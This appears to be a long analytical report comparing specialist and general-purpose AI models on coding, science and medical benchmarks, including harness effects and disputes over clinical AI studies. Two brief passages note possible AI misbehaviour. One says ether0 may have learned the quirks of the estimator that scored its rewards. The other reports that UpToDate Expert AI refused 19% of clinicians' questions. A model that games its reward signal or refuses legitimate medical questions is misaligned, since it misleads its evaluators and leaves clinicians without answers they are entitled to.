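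The small coding model was much weaker outside programming. On a simulated retail help desk, where models use tools to handle customers' requests, it scored 25.4 and the general 235B model scored 74.6. Code training can't be the main reason for the gap, because Qwen3-Coder 480B, also a coding model, scored 77.5.

### Cursor's Composer and its base model

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published one of the best comparisons between a coding model and its base model. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model with 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. It continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor.

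| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, other published score | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers repairs in several programming languages, the gain from code training is either 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on the Kimi score used. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 10.9 points with either score. The gain is largest on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, which must be partly because Composer 2 trained in the same harness on similar tasks.

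Even so, CursorBench may be closer to real work than the public tests. Its tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who tend to write short, vague requests. A typical task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public tests, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. Someone using Composer could therefore get most of the 25-point gain inside Cursor's editor but much less elsewhere.

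The Cursor team also tested whether continued pretraining was worthwhile. It trained three versions of a smaller Qwen coding model with different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that better predicted Cursor's own code ended up with higher rewards. Pretraining loss predicted later performance well here, probably because the team measured it on the kind of text used in the tasks.

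By July 2026, Cursor's successor model, Composer 2.5, had scored 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench at an average cost of $0.55 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about a point more at their highest listed settings, but cost $7.59 and $4.37 per task respectively. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% at its highest setting, for $18.02. Specialisation had brought Composer level with most frontier models at a fraction of the cost, but Composer still trailed the best one by almost ten points.

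Composer is a specialist model but not a small one, and Cursor has since decided to build a larger one. 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026) reports that in June the company announced a model with over 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on more than 100,000 chips. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, argued that scale was the only lasting advantage at this stage. Cursor has unusually good data on how programmers work, so its decision suggests that a company with such data still needs a strong base model.

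### The gap on long tasks in late 2026

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office tasks, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, at an average cost of $1.41. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% at about ten times the cost. Each passed task therefore cost roughly $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus, which reduces Ergo's cost advantage to about eight times. The advantage is smaller still if engineers have to find and redo the failed tasks.

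Amazon (2026) also published results on other tests, which give very different impressions of the same models.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

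Both open-weight models beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public test, but on very long tasks Opus scored about three times as high as Ergo. That gap is probably real, because Amazon kept the tasks in its own tests out of Ergo's training and had no obvious reason to choose tests that a competitor would win by so much.

A lack of parameters is unlikely to explain this gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. That makes it one of the largest open-weight models, yet it ranked below Ergo on three of the four tests. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of their lead comes from size and how much from training.

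### What training data does when size stays the same

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much training can change a model of fixed size. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's figures for a test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro with all of the new training solved 90.5%. The public version, which Moonshot trained without material about cyberattacks to limit misuse, solved 81%.

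The missing material therefore accounted for 9.5 points on a test that closely matched it. The rest of the new training raised the score by almost 48 points, which suggests that a model can learn much of a narrow skill from general programming practice. Moonshot ran the test itself, and a result for one skill in one model can't show how much scores in other fields would fall after a similar cut.

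### Understanding what developers write

Programmers also read and write a lot of ordinary text, such as bug reports, requirements and forum posts. Peña and Herbold (2025), in *SELU*, collected 22 tasks involving such text. Some involve deciding whether a report describes a bug or whether a comment is rude, and one involves estimating how much effort a piece of work will take. They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on labelled examples for each task, but prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written instructions and either three examples or none. The scores below are averages over 20 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and mostly use a version of F1 that counts every category equally.

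| Model | Parameters (billions) | Trained mainly on code? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | no | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | no | 0.747 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 3 | yes | 0.734 |
| BERT base | 0.11 | no | 0.716 |
| Code Llama 7B | 7 | yes | 0.714 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7 | yes | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | undisclosed | no | 0.601 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three examples | undisclosed | no | 0.592 |

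Neither size nor code pretraining made much overall difference. BERT base scored about the same as Code Llama, which has over 60 times as many parameters. The results include three pairs of models with similar designs and sizes, each with one general model and one trained on code. CodeBERT scored 0.714 and RoBERTa base 0.711, and in the other two pairs T5 scored 0.002 higher than CodeT5+.

These averages combine tasks with slightly different results. Code pretraining helped slightly with text close to the code, such as comments inside a program, while general models did slightly better on conversations between developers. Code pretraining helped most on multi-label tasks, in which one comment can belong to several categories. These were also the hardest classification tasks, with the lowest average scores.

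The study probably understates the effect of both size and code training. Peña and Herbold used nearly the same training settings for every model, and some of the larger ones seem to have trained badly. BERT large, for example, scored 0.09 less than BERT base. They also removed blocks of code, the material that a code model should handle best, from the text. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and they received at most three examples per question, while the fine-tuned models trained on hundreds or thousands. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model would do today.

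### How the surrounding software changes the score

A harness determines which tools a model has, how much of a repository it can read, whether it can run tests, and when it must stop. In most current harnesses, the model chooses each command and can try again if a test fails. Others follow a fixed sequence in which the model finds the faulty lines and then writes one correction.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three coding models in six harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved. Devstral Small, from the French company Mistral, uses all of its parameters for every token.

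| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion, 3 active) | 63 | 61 | 22 | 57 | 39 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion, 3 active) | 42 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral Small (24 billion, all active) | 54 | 44 | 31 | 22 | 17 | 27 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 28 to 44 points, compared with 9 to 35 points for changing the model within one harness. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness, with Qwen3-Coder-Next first in OpenHands and last in SWE-agent. Part of the spread comes from AutoCodeRover and Agentless, which ran without some of their usual testing steps. Without those two, changing the harness still moved the score by 41 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral. The difference for GLM-4.7-Flash was only 9 points, which could be chance with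 100 tasks.

Devstral did best by far in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped to develop it. A coding model can therefore specialise in a harness as well as in code. The Qwen Team also found that training in OpenHands carried over poorly to SWE-agent.

The Qwen Team reported a score of 70.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent, but Zhao and colleagues measured 22%. Their different task sets can hardly explain a gap of almost 50 points, because their results with OpenHands are only about 8 points apart (71.3% and 63%). A more likely cause is a difference in configuration, such as the limit on how long a run may last.

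The format in which a model must write its commands can also affect how well it performs. The Qwen Team tested how reliably ten models followed the formats of five coding tools. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 14 to 84 depending on the tool, and GLM-4.7's from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was trained on many formats, scored between 83 and 98. A model that gets the format wrong may be unable to open a file even if it could fix the bug in it.

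The harness also affects what a small model costs to run. Among the four harnesses in which the model chooses its own commands, tokens used per solved task varied more than twentyfold between combinations of model and harness. A team that picks a small model to save money could lose the saving by running it in a harness that uses many more tokens.

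## In science, when does a specialist model beat a general-purpose one?

Specialist models still lead on narrow scientific tasks with plenty of training examples, such as working out which chemicals to combine to make a given molecule. General-purpose models do better on broad scientific questions. In 2026 they also began to beat specialist models at predicting the properties of molecules when only a few dozen measurements are available.

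Scientists use two kinds of specialist model. Scientific language models, such as ether0 and TxGemma, are general language models with extra training on science. Models such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 work on protein sequences, DNA or three-dimensional structures, and can't hold a conversation.

### Language models trained on science

Meta trained Galactica, an early scientific language model, from scratch on a curated collection of scientific text. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the 120-billion-parameter version scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Google's 540-billion-parameter general model, PaLM, scored 8.8%. Developers of general models now train on much of the same literature, so newer science models usually start from a general model.

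| Model | Parameters (billions) | Starting model | Main extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma (2025) | 2, 9 or 27 | Gemma 2 | 7 million examples from 66 drug-development tasks |
| ether0 (2025) | 24 | Mistral Small | Reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | about 250 | Qwen3 | 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | 1,000 (22 active) | Intern-S1 | 6 trillion tokens of text and images |

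ether0 reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that turns a molecule into a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe its training. They first fine-tuned Mistral Small on 14,021 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1. They then trained seven copies by reinforcement learning, each on its own group of tasks, and used the copies' correct answers to train a single model. A last round of reinforcement learning covered every task.

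The finished model beat general models, including Claude and OpenAI's o1, on every type of task that involved writing out a molecule or reaction. On multiple-choice questions, it scored slightly below o1, at 50.1% compared with 52.2%. After 46,000 training examples, it predicted the product of a reaction correctly 70% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Molecular Transformer, an older specialist trained on nearly 480,000 reactions. But the training removed Mistral Small's ability to chat and follow general instructions.

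Some of ether0's lead may come from having trained with the same programs that scored its test answers, since they also set its rewards in training. In one task, ether0 had to change a molecule's solubility, and another machine-learning model estimated whether it had succeeded. ether0 could have learned that estimator's quirks as well as some chemistry.

TxGemma predicts drug properties, such as toxicity and whether a drug will reach the brain. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) report in *TxGemma* that the model's largest version beat the best specialist model on 26 of 66 tasks and came within 10% of it on another 24. It also beat what they call the leading "generalist" on 45 tasks, but that model was Google's earlier drug-development model, not a chatbot.

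Tuning Gemma 2 only for drug predictions also lowered its score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, from 75.4% to 53.6%. Wang and colleagues then trained a chat version on 30% drug data and 70% general data. It scored 73.9% on MMLU, and its drug predictions were typically 11% worse than those of the prediction-only version but 30% better than Gemma 2's.

### A very large science model

Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1-Pro is as large as many general-purpose models. The table gives some of the results in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

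| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instruction: DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Mol-Instructions: molecules and proteins | 48.8 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
| SmolInstruct: small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench: properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MSEarth-MCQ: earth science | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| MicroVQA: microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
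| SFE: scientific images and data | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |

The science model won easily on the first four tests and lost to Gemini on the last three. Its largest lead was on Biology-Instruction, and its developers had trained it on that dataset's training examples. Mol-Instructions and SmolInstruct also come with large training sets in the same format as their tests. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were probably trained on far fewer examples in these formats. The team also ran the first four tests with reasoning turned off, which would have held the general models back if the setting applied to them too.

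The same team compared Intern-S1-Pro with a smaller biology specialist trained on the same underlying data. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5, against 39.2 for the specialist. Nearly half of the difference in averages came from two tasks, predicting how brightly a protein glows and predicting which reaction an enzyme speeds up. The developers had also rewritten the data in more fluent language and given Intern-S1-Pro far more general training, so size is only one possible cause. The result still weakens the case for small specialists, because a developer with good biology data may get more from adding it to a large model.

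### Science models on other people's tests

Scientific language models look much weaker on tests that their own developers did not choose. *MolecularIQ* (2026) tests models on the structure of molecules and checks the answers with a program. Eight of the ten chemistry models it compares with their base models scored lower than the base. ether0 scored 6.5% against 8.3% for its base, Mistral Small, and TxGemma 27B scored 4.9% against 6.9% for Gemma 2 27B. The clearest exception was ChemDFM-R 14B, which scored 8.6% against 6.5% for its base. Every score was below 10%, so the test was very hard for models of this size. A weakened ability to follow instructions may also account for some of the losses.

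*From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports that a team at a 2025 hackathon tested three models on 75 multiple-choice problems from ether0's dataset. ether0 solved 25, DeepSeek R1 solved 24 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12. ether0 therefore roughly matched DeepSeek R1, a general model 28 times its size, but the test used only the kind of problems ether0 had trained on.

General models also did better on *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests whether models can reason from images of real experimental results. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%. The best science model, the 397-billion-parameter successor to the Intern-S1 models, scored 29.0%. The averages mix models of different sizes and training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of specialisation.

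*BEAKER* (2026) controls for size but not for the base model. On tasks from automated chemistry laboratories, neither a chemistry model nor a small Intern-S1 model beat the general Qwen3-VL 8B overall. The Intern-S1 model did beat it at following procedures in long videos, a task that required recalling precise scientific terms. Chemists have published far more about molecules and reactions than about how a half-assembled apparatus looks, so a model's chemical training may cover little about the laboratory itself.

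*RxnOptBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the conditions for a reaction, such as the solvent and catalyst. The chemistry-tuned models did no better than chance on its 4,773 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on questions that asked for all the conditions at once, with 36.8%.

### ChemBench and Humanity's Last Exam

ChemBench is a chemistry test designed to compare models with expert chemists. On a 236-question version, Wang and colleagues list an average score of 27.0% for the human experts and 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions range from organic chemistry to toxicology, and few chemists know all these fields well, so the human average understates how chemists would do in their own specialty.

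Scientific training barely raised the best score on the full test. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports 83.4% for Intern-S1, 83.3% for Grok-4, 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.6% for o3. The training did help relative to Qwen3 235B, which scored 75.8% and is a general model from the family on which Intern-S1 was built.

The leading models of 2025 score so close together on ChemBench that it is a poor way to rank their successors. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models can often answer ChemBench questions by eliminating wrong options, without reasoning about the chemistry. It cites scores of 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1, although only o1 reasons at length.

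Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, left much more room for improvement. The best model scored 8% when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the test in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone probably don't explain such a large gain. General models have become much better at difficult academic questions without a separate version for each science.

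### How a protein model works

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, shows how different the other sort of specialist is. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. ESM3 handles it in four steps:

1. The input has several rows of tokens, with an entry in each row for every position in the chain. One row gives the amino acid, another gives a code for the local three-dimensional shape, and others describe the protein's function.
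2. During training, a program hides some of the tokens in each row. The model gives a probability to every possible token at each hidden position, using whatever is still visible on both sides and in the other rows.
3. The training goal is to minimise the loss on the hidden tokens. Chatbots have the same goal in pretraining, but they see only the text that comes before.
4. To use the model, a biologist fills in what is known and leaves the rest hidden. Given only the amino acids, ESM3 predicts the shape, and given only the shape, it proposes amino acids. A separate decoder with 700 million parameters turns the shape codes into coordinates.

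Protein models can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful without training on labelled examples. Suppose a model gives the usual amino acid at some position a probability of 0.6 and the mutant one 0.003. The score is ln(0.003/0.6), or about −5.3, which suggests that natural selection has usually removed the change. Biologists used ESM1b, a protein model with only 650 million parameters, to score all roughly 450 million possible changes of this kind in human proteins.

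Other models have different inputs and goals. Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules, such as a protein and a drug, and predicts where their atoms will sit when the molecules bind. It learned to do this by removing random noise added to the atoms' positions in known structures.

A chatbot's parameter count is a poor predictor of how well it would model proteins, because most of its parameters store patterns from human writing. A biology textbook may explain what an enzyme does, but it will not list the millions of related sequences from which a protein model learns which positions can change.

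*AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that even among protein models, larger ones do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports that adding software around the model improved all 71 model configurations tested on ProteinGym, a large collection of mutation experiments. The average rank correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.068, a useful gain given that the best specialist scores 0.556.

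### Can chatbots now read proteins?

General models have recently become good at interpreting protein sequences. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested four of them without tools. In one experiment, they changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to work. Claude Fable 5.2 called only 3 of 58 such proteins active. When they made the same type of change elsewhere in the same proteins, it called all 58 active. The model was therefore responding to the position of the change, not just recognising the enzyme's family.

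The models did less well on proteins with no close relative among previously published structures. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the function of 5 out of 12. It correctly labelled 76% of positions as helix, strand or neither, whereas giving every position the same label would have been correct for at most 57%. Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold or any other specialist model on these proteins, so their results show the progress of general models but can't establish whether they match specialists.

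In one direct comparison, PG-LLM, thirteen general models ranked protein variants in 276 tasks. The best general model beat most specialists that use only the protein sequence, but not the leading specialist.

Claude's ability to predict protein sequences may itself come from specialist training. Xinming Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein models. They concluded that Anthropic had trained Claude on protein sequences at scale. Models from other companies showed little or no such ability in the same test, so general training alone doesn't seem to produce it.

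### Predicting and designing molecules

The most striking win for general models is in chemistry. In *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) gave models the values of a property for 60 molecules and asked them to predict the values for 40 others. GPT-6 Astra only received these examples in its prompt. Eleven chemical models, already trained on large collections of molecular structures, were either trained further on the 60 examples or used to produce numerical descriptions of the molecules for a separate prediction program.

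In the next table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing the average or, for the last property, guessing at random.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty electron orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy change on entering water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
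| Blocking the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The chemical models were a fairly weak comparison. The −4.66 means that the method chosen on a handful of validation molecules failed badly on the test. On the three properties in the middle of the table, a general program for predicting from tables, using traditional hand-designed descriptions of molecules, beat the best chemical model (0.70, 0.86 and 0.64). But Astra beat this combination too.

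Memorisation is a more serious concern, since these measurements have been public for years. When Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the 60 known values among the molecules, general models still made some good predictions. The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised some answers, but point out that a good chemist would also ignore nonsensical examples and reason from the structure. Testing the models on unpublished measurements would show which explanation is right.

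More data helped the specialist models catch up. For orbital energy, the best chemical model scored 0.91 with 1,000 examples, close to Astra's 0.93, and 0.97 with 10,000. Astra was not tested with 10,000 examples, and lists that long are hard to fit into a prompt. A laboratory starting on a new class of compounds should probably try a general model first, while one with thousands of measurements has good reason to train its own specialist model.

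Specialist models do very well at working backwards from a molecule to its ingredients, a task with plenty of data. *RxnNano* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters got 69.8% right, or 75.1% with extra information about which atoms go where. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, got at most 12.2%. The gap with a current frontier model is probably smaller, because DeepSeek V3 is old and this kind of test usually accepts only the recorded recipe, even if another would work.

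Results are mixed when models design new molecules. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), Claude Opus 5 beat GenMol, a specialist molecule generator, at producing molecules close in structure to the painkiller celecoxib (0.594 against 0.463). GenMol scored much higher at designing molecules to bind to a dopamine receptor (0.924 against 0.524). Celecoxib is a well-known drug, so text about it in Claude's training data may have helped.

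### General models that use specialist ones

A laboratory can also let a general model call a specialist as a tool. Wang and colleagues built such a system, Agentic-Tx, by giving Gemini 18 tools. Some used TxGemma to predict toxicity or the result of an early clinical trial, and others searched the web or looked up genes and molecules. The table shows Gemini's accuracy with and without the tools. The drug-candidate questions ask which of two molecules is the better prospect, and the exam has 235 multiple-choice questions in chemistry and biology.

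| Gemini version | Drug candidates: alone | With tools | Humanity's Last Exam: alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro | 55.6 | 65.0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| 2.5 Pro | 65.5 | 66.2 | 17.9 | 20.1 |

On drug candidates, the tools added 9.4 points to the oldest Gemini's score but only 0.7 to that of the newest, which had almost caught up without them. On the exam, the newest model gained 2.2 points, or about five questions. Gemini mostly used the search tools on the exam, so TxGemma may have contributed very little.

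A specialist that performs worse than a general model when used alone may still be worth buying if it supplies predictions that the general model cannot make. The relevant test compares the general model's performance with and without the specialist, ideally with all other tools unchanged. The Agentic-Tx experiment did not keep the other tools unchanged.

Cost is another reason to combine general and specialist models. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), general models operated Rosetta, an established program for protein design. Their designs were about as good as those from two specialist models, ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen, but the specialists cost almost nothing to run by comparison. When a general model can call ProteinMPNN, there is little reason to have it do the same work at greater expense.

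A specialist can also be a module added to a larger model. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), adding a 4-billion-parameter memory module to a 397-billion-parameter science model raised its biology score from 56.9 to 60.3 without changing the larger model's parameters.

General models have also begun to build specialist models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for over a week to collect data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. It then designed and trained a model to find cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. According to Anthropic, this model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was 100 times larger.

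## In medicine, do clinical AI tools beat general-purpose models?

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a specialist model, led on medical exams in early 2023. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). By the end of 2023, Nori and colleagues had raised GPT-4's score above 90% through prompting alone. A developer with a strong general model no longer seemed to need a separate medical one, at least for passing exams.

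Doctors now mostly choose between a general chatbot and a clinical tool such as OpenEvidence. Clinical tools typically search guidelines and journals and add the relevant passages to a language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In the summer of 2026, three studies compared such tools with frontier models. The frontier models did better in the first study, and the clinical tools did better in the other two.

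### The NYU Langone study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first compared two clinical tools with general models on two public tests. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI comes with a subscription to UpToDate, a medical reference work, at about $699 a year. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. It pitted the tools against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of questions:

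- 500 exam questions from MedQA.
- 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench.
- 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT while at work.

Both clinical tools performed worse than all three general models on every set, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* The researchers consider the third set their main evidence. Twelve US physicians rated the answers blind, three to each answer, from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, as a free alternative.

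The table draws on the paper's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. The last column counts the problems that physicians described in optional notes on low-scoring answers.

| System | Average rating | Questions refused | Problems noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 |
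| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 | 6% | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 |

As a group, the general models clearly outperformed the other tools, and no difference within either group was statistically significant. OpenEvidence did no better than a free search summary.

The two clinical tools seem to have scored lower than the general models for different reasons. OpenEvidence's weakest score was 2.84 for clarity. If the overall rating is a simple average of the four scores, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so its low clarity score could account for nearly half of its gap with Claude. UpToDate may have scored lower because it refused a fifth of the questions. The paper doesn't make clear how physicians scored refusals, but if these averaged between 1 and 2, the answers UpToDate did give averaged roughly 3.4 to 3.7, about the same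 as the general models. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that declines some questions and answers the rest well.

Physicians could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing invented information. The systems did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.55 and p = 0.42), but 100 questions are too few to detect anything but a large difference in rare events. In their written notes, however, physicians described 12 cases in which OpenEvidence left out something critical to safety, compared with 2 to 4 for each general model and 3 for UpToDate. Writing a note was optional, so these counts are only suggestive.

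The physicians agreed much more on how the systems ranked than on individual answers. All twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools, and agreement between their rankings was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W). Agreement on single answers was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha). Most disagreements were small, with 89 to 95% of paired ratings no more than one point apart. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about an answer, but each system's average over 300 ratings is fairly stable.

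### Objections to the study

The first version of the study had no physician ratings. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded all the HealthBench answers. OpenAI had also written the test, and its GPT-5 scored highest. A peer reviewer objected that this was circular. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of the three general models and added the 100 clinicians' questions. The reviewer replied that the panel was still circular, because the models doing the grading were also being tested.

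Later evidence supports the reviewer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each one. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, which controls for the quality of the answer. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. All eight showed this bias, and it persisted with or without a list of grading criteria. On HealthBench in the NYU study, each general model had one judge out of three that was liable to favour it, and the clinical tools had none.

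Another weakness is that the team collected the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025 but tested the general models in February 2026, which gave the general models three to five months of extra development. For the clinicians' questions, the team queried every system in February.

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract it. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, argued that the general models had seen the public tests and their answers in training, while OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* lists further complaints, including that one OpenEvidence answer was marked down by 20% on HealthBench for lacking a particular email header. Contamination and odd marking rules could have distorted the results on the public tests, but they cannot explain the result on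 the clinicians' questions, which were private and graded by physicians.

OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the 100 questions. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the team published its scoring guide and some examples but not the full set. These criticisms are fair, because an outsider can't check whether the questions were typical.

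OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required.

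The peer reviewers had also worried about how the researchers reached each system. The researchers queried the general models through an API, a direct connection between programs, but typed every question for the clinical tools into a web page by hand. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API, but this difference in access turned out to matter more than it first seemed. One reviewer suggested giving all the answers the same length or format. The researchers declined, saying that layout is part of what a doctor gets from a product.

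### The study of OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The researchers released their results less than two weeks later in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. As a check, they added 187 questions from HealthBench.

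The judges were 149 practising physicians from 36 states. Each saw questions from their own specialty, with two anonymous answers side by side in identical formatting. On each of five criteria, they chose the better answer or called the two about equal. Two-thirds were assigned to see only the text, which was the main test, and the rest also saw citations.

The researchers measured each system's win difference, its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. For example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of direct comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest, a win difference of about 30 points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three in the main test.

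| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence won on every criterion, by 25 to 39 points, but physicians judged many of its winning answers only slightly better. Counting only answers they called "much better" reduced its lead in accuracy to 9.6 points.

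Answer length explains some of the ranking. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score was slightly positive in the few where its answer was longer. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 36 points when its answer was longer and by 17 when it was shorter.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid them. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The researchers also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can have new physicians judge the same answers.

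OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the survey, so those who liked the company may have been more likely to respond. About half of the participants already had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style. Its lead in accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the others, so familiarity may have inflated the lead but doesn't fully explain it.

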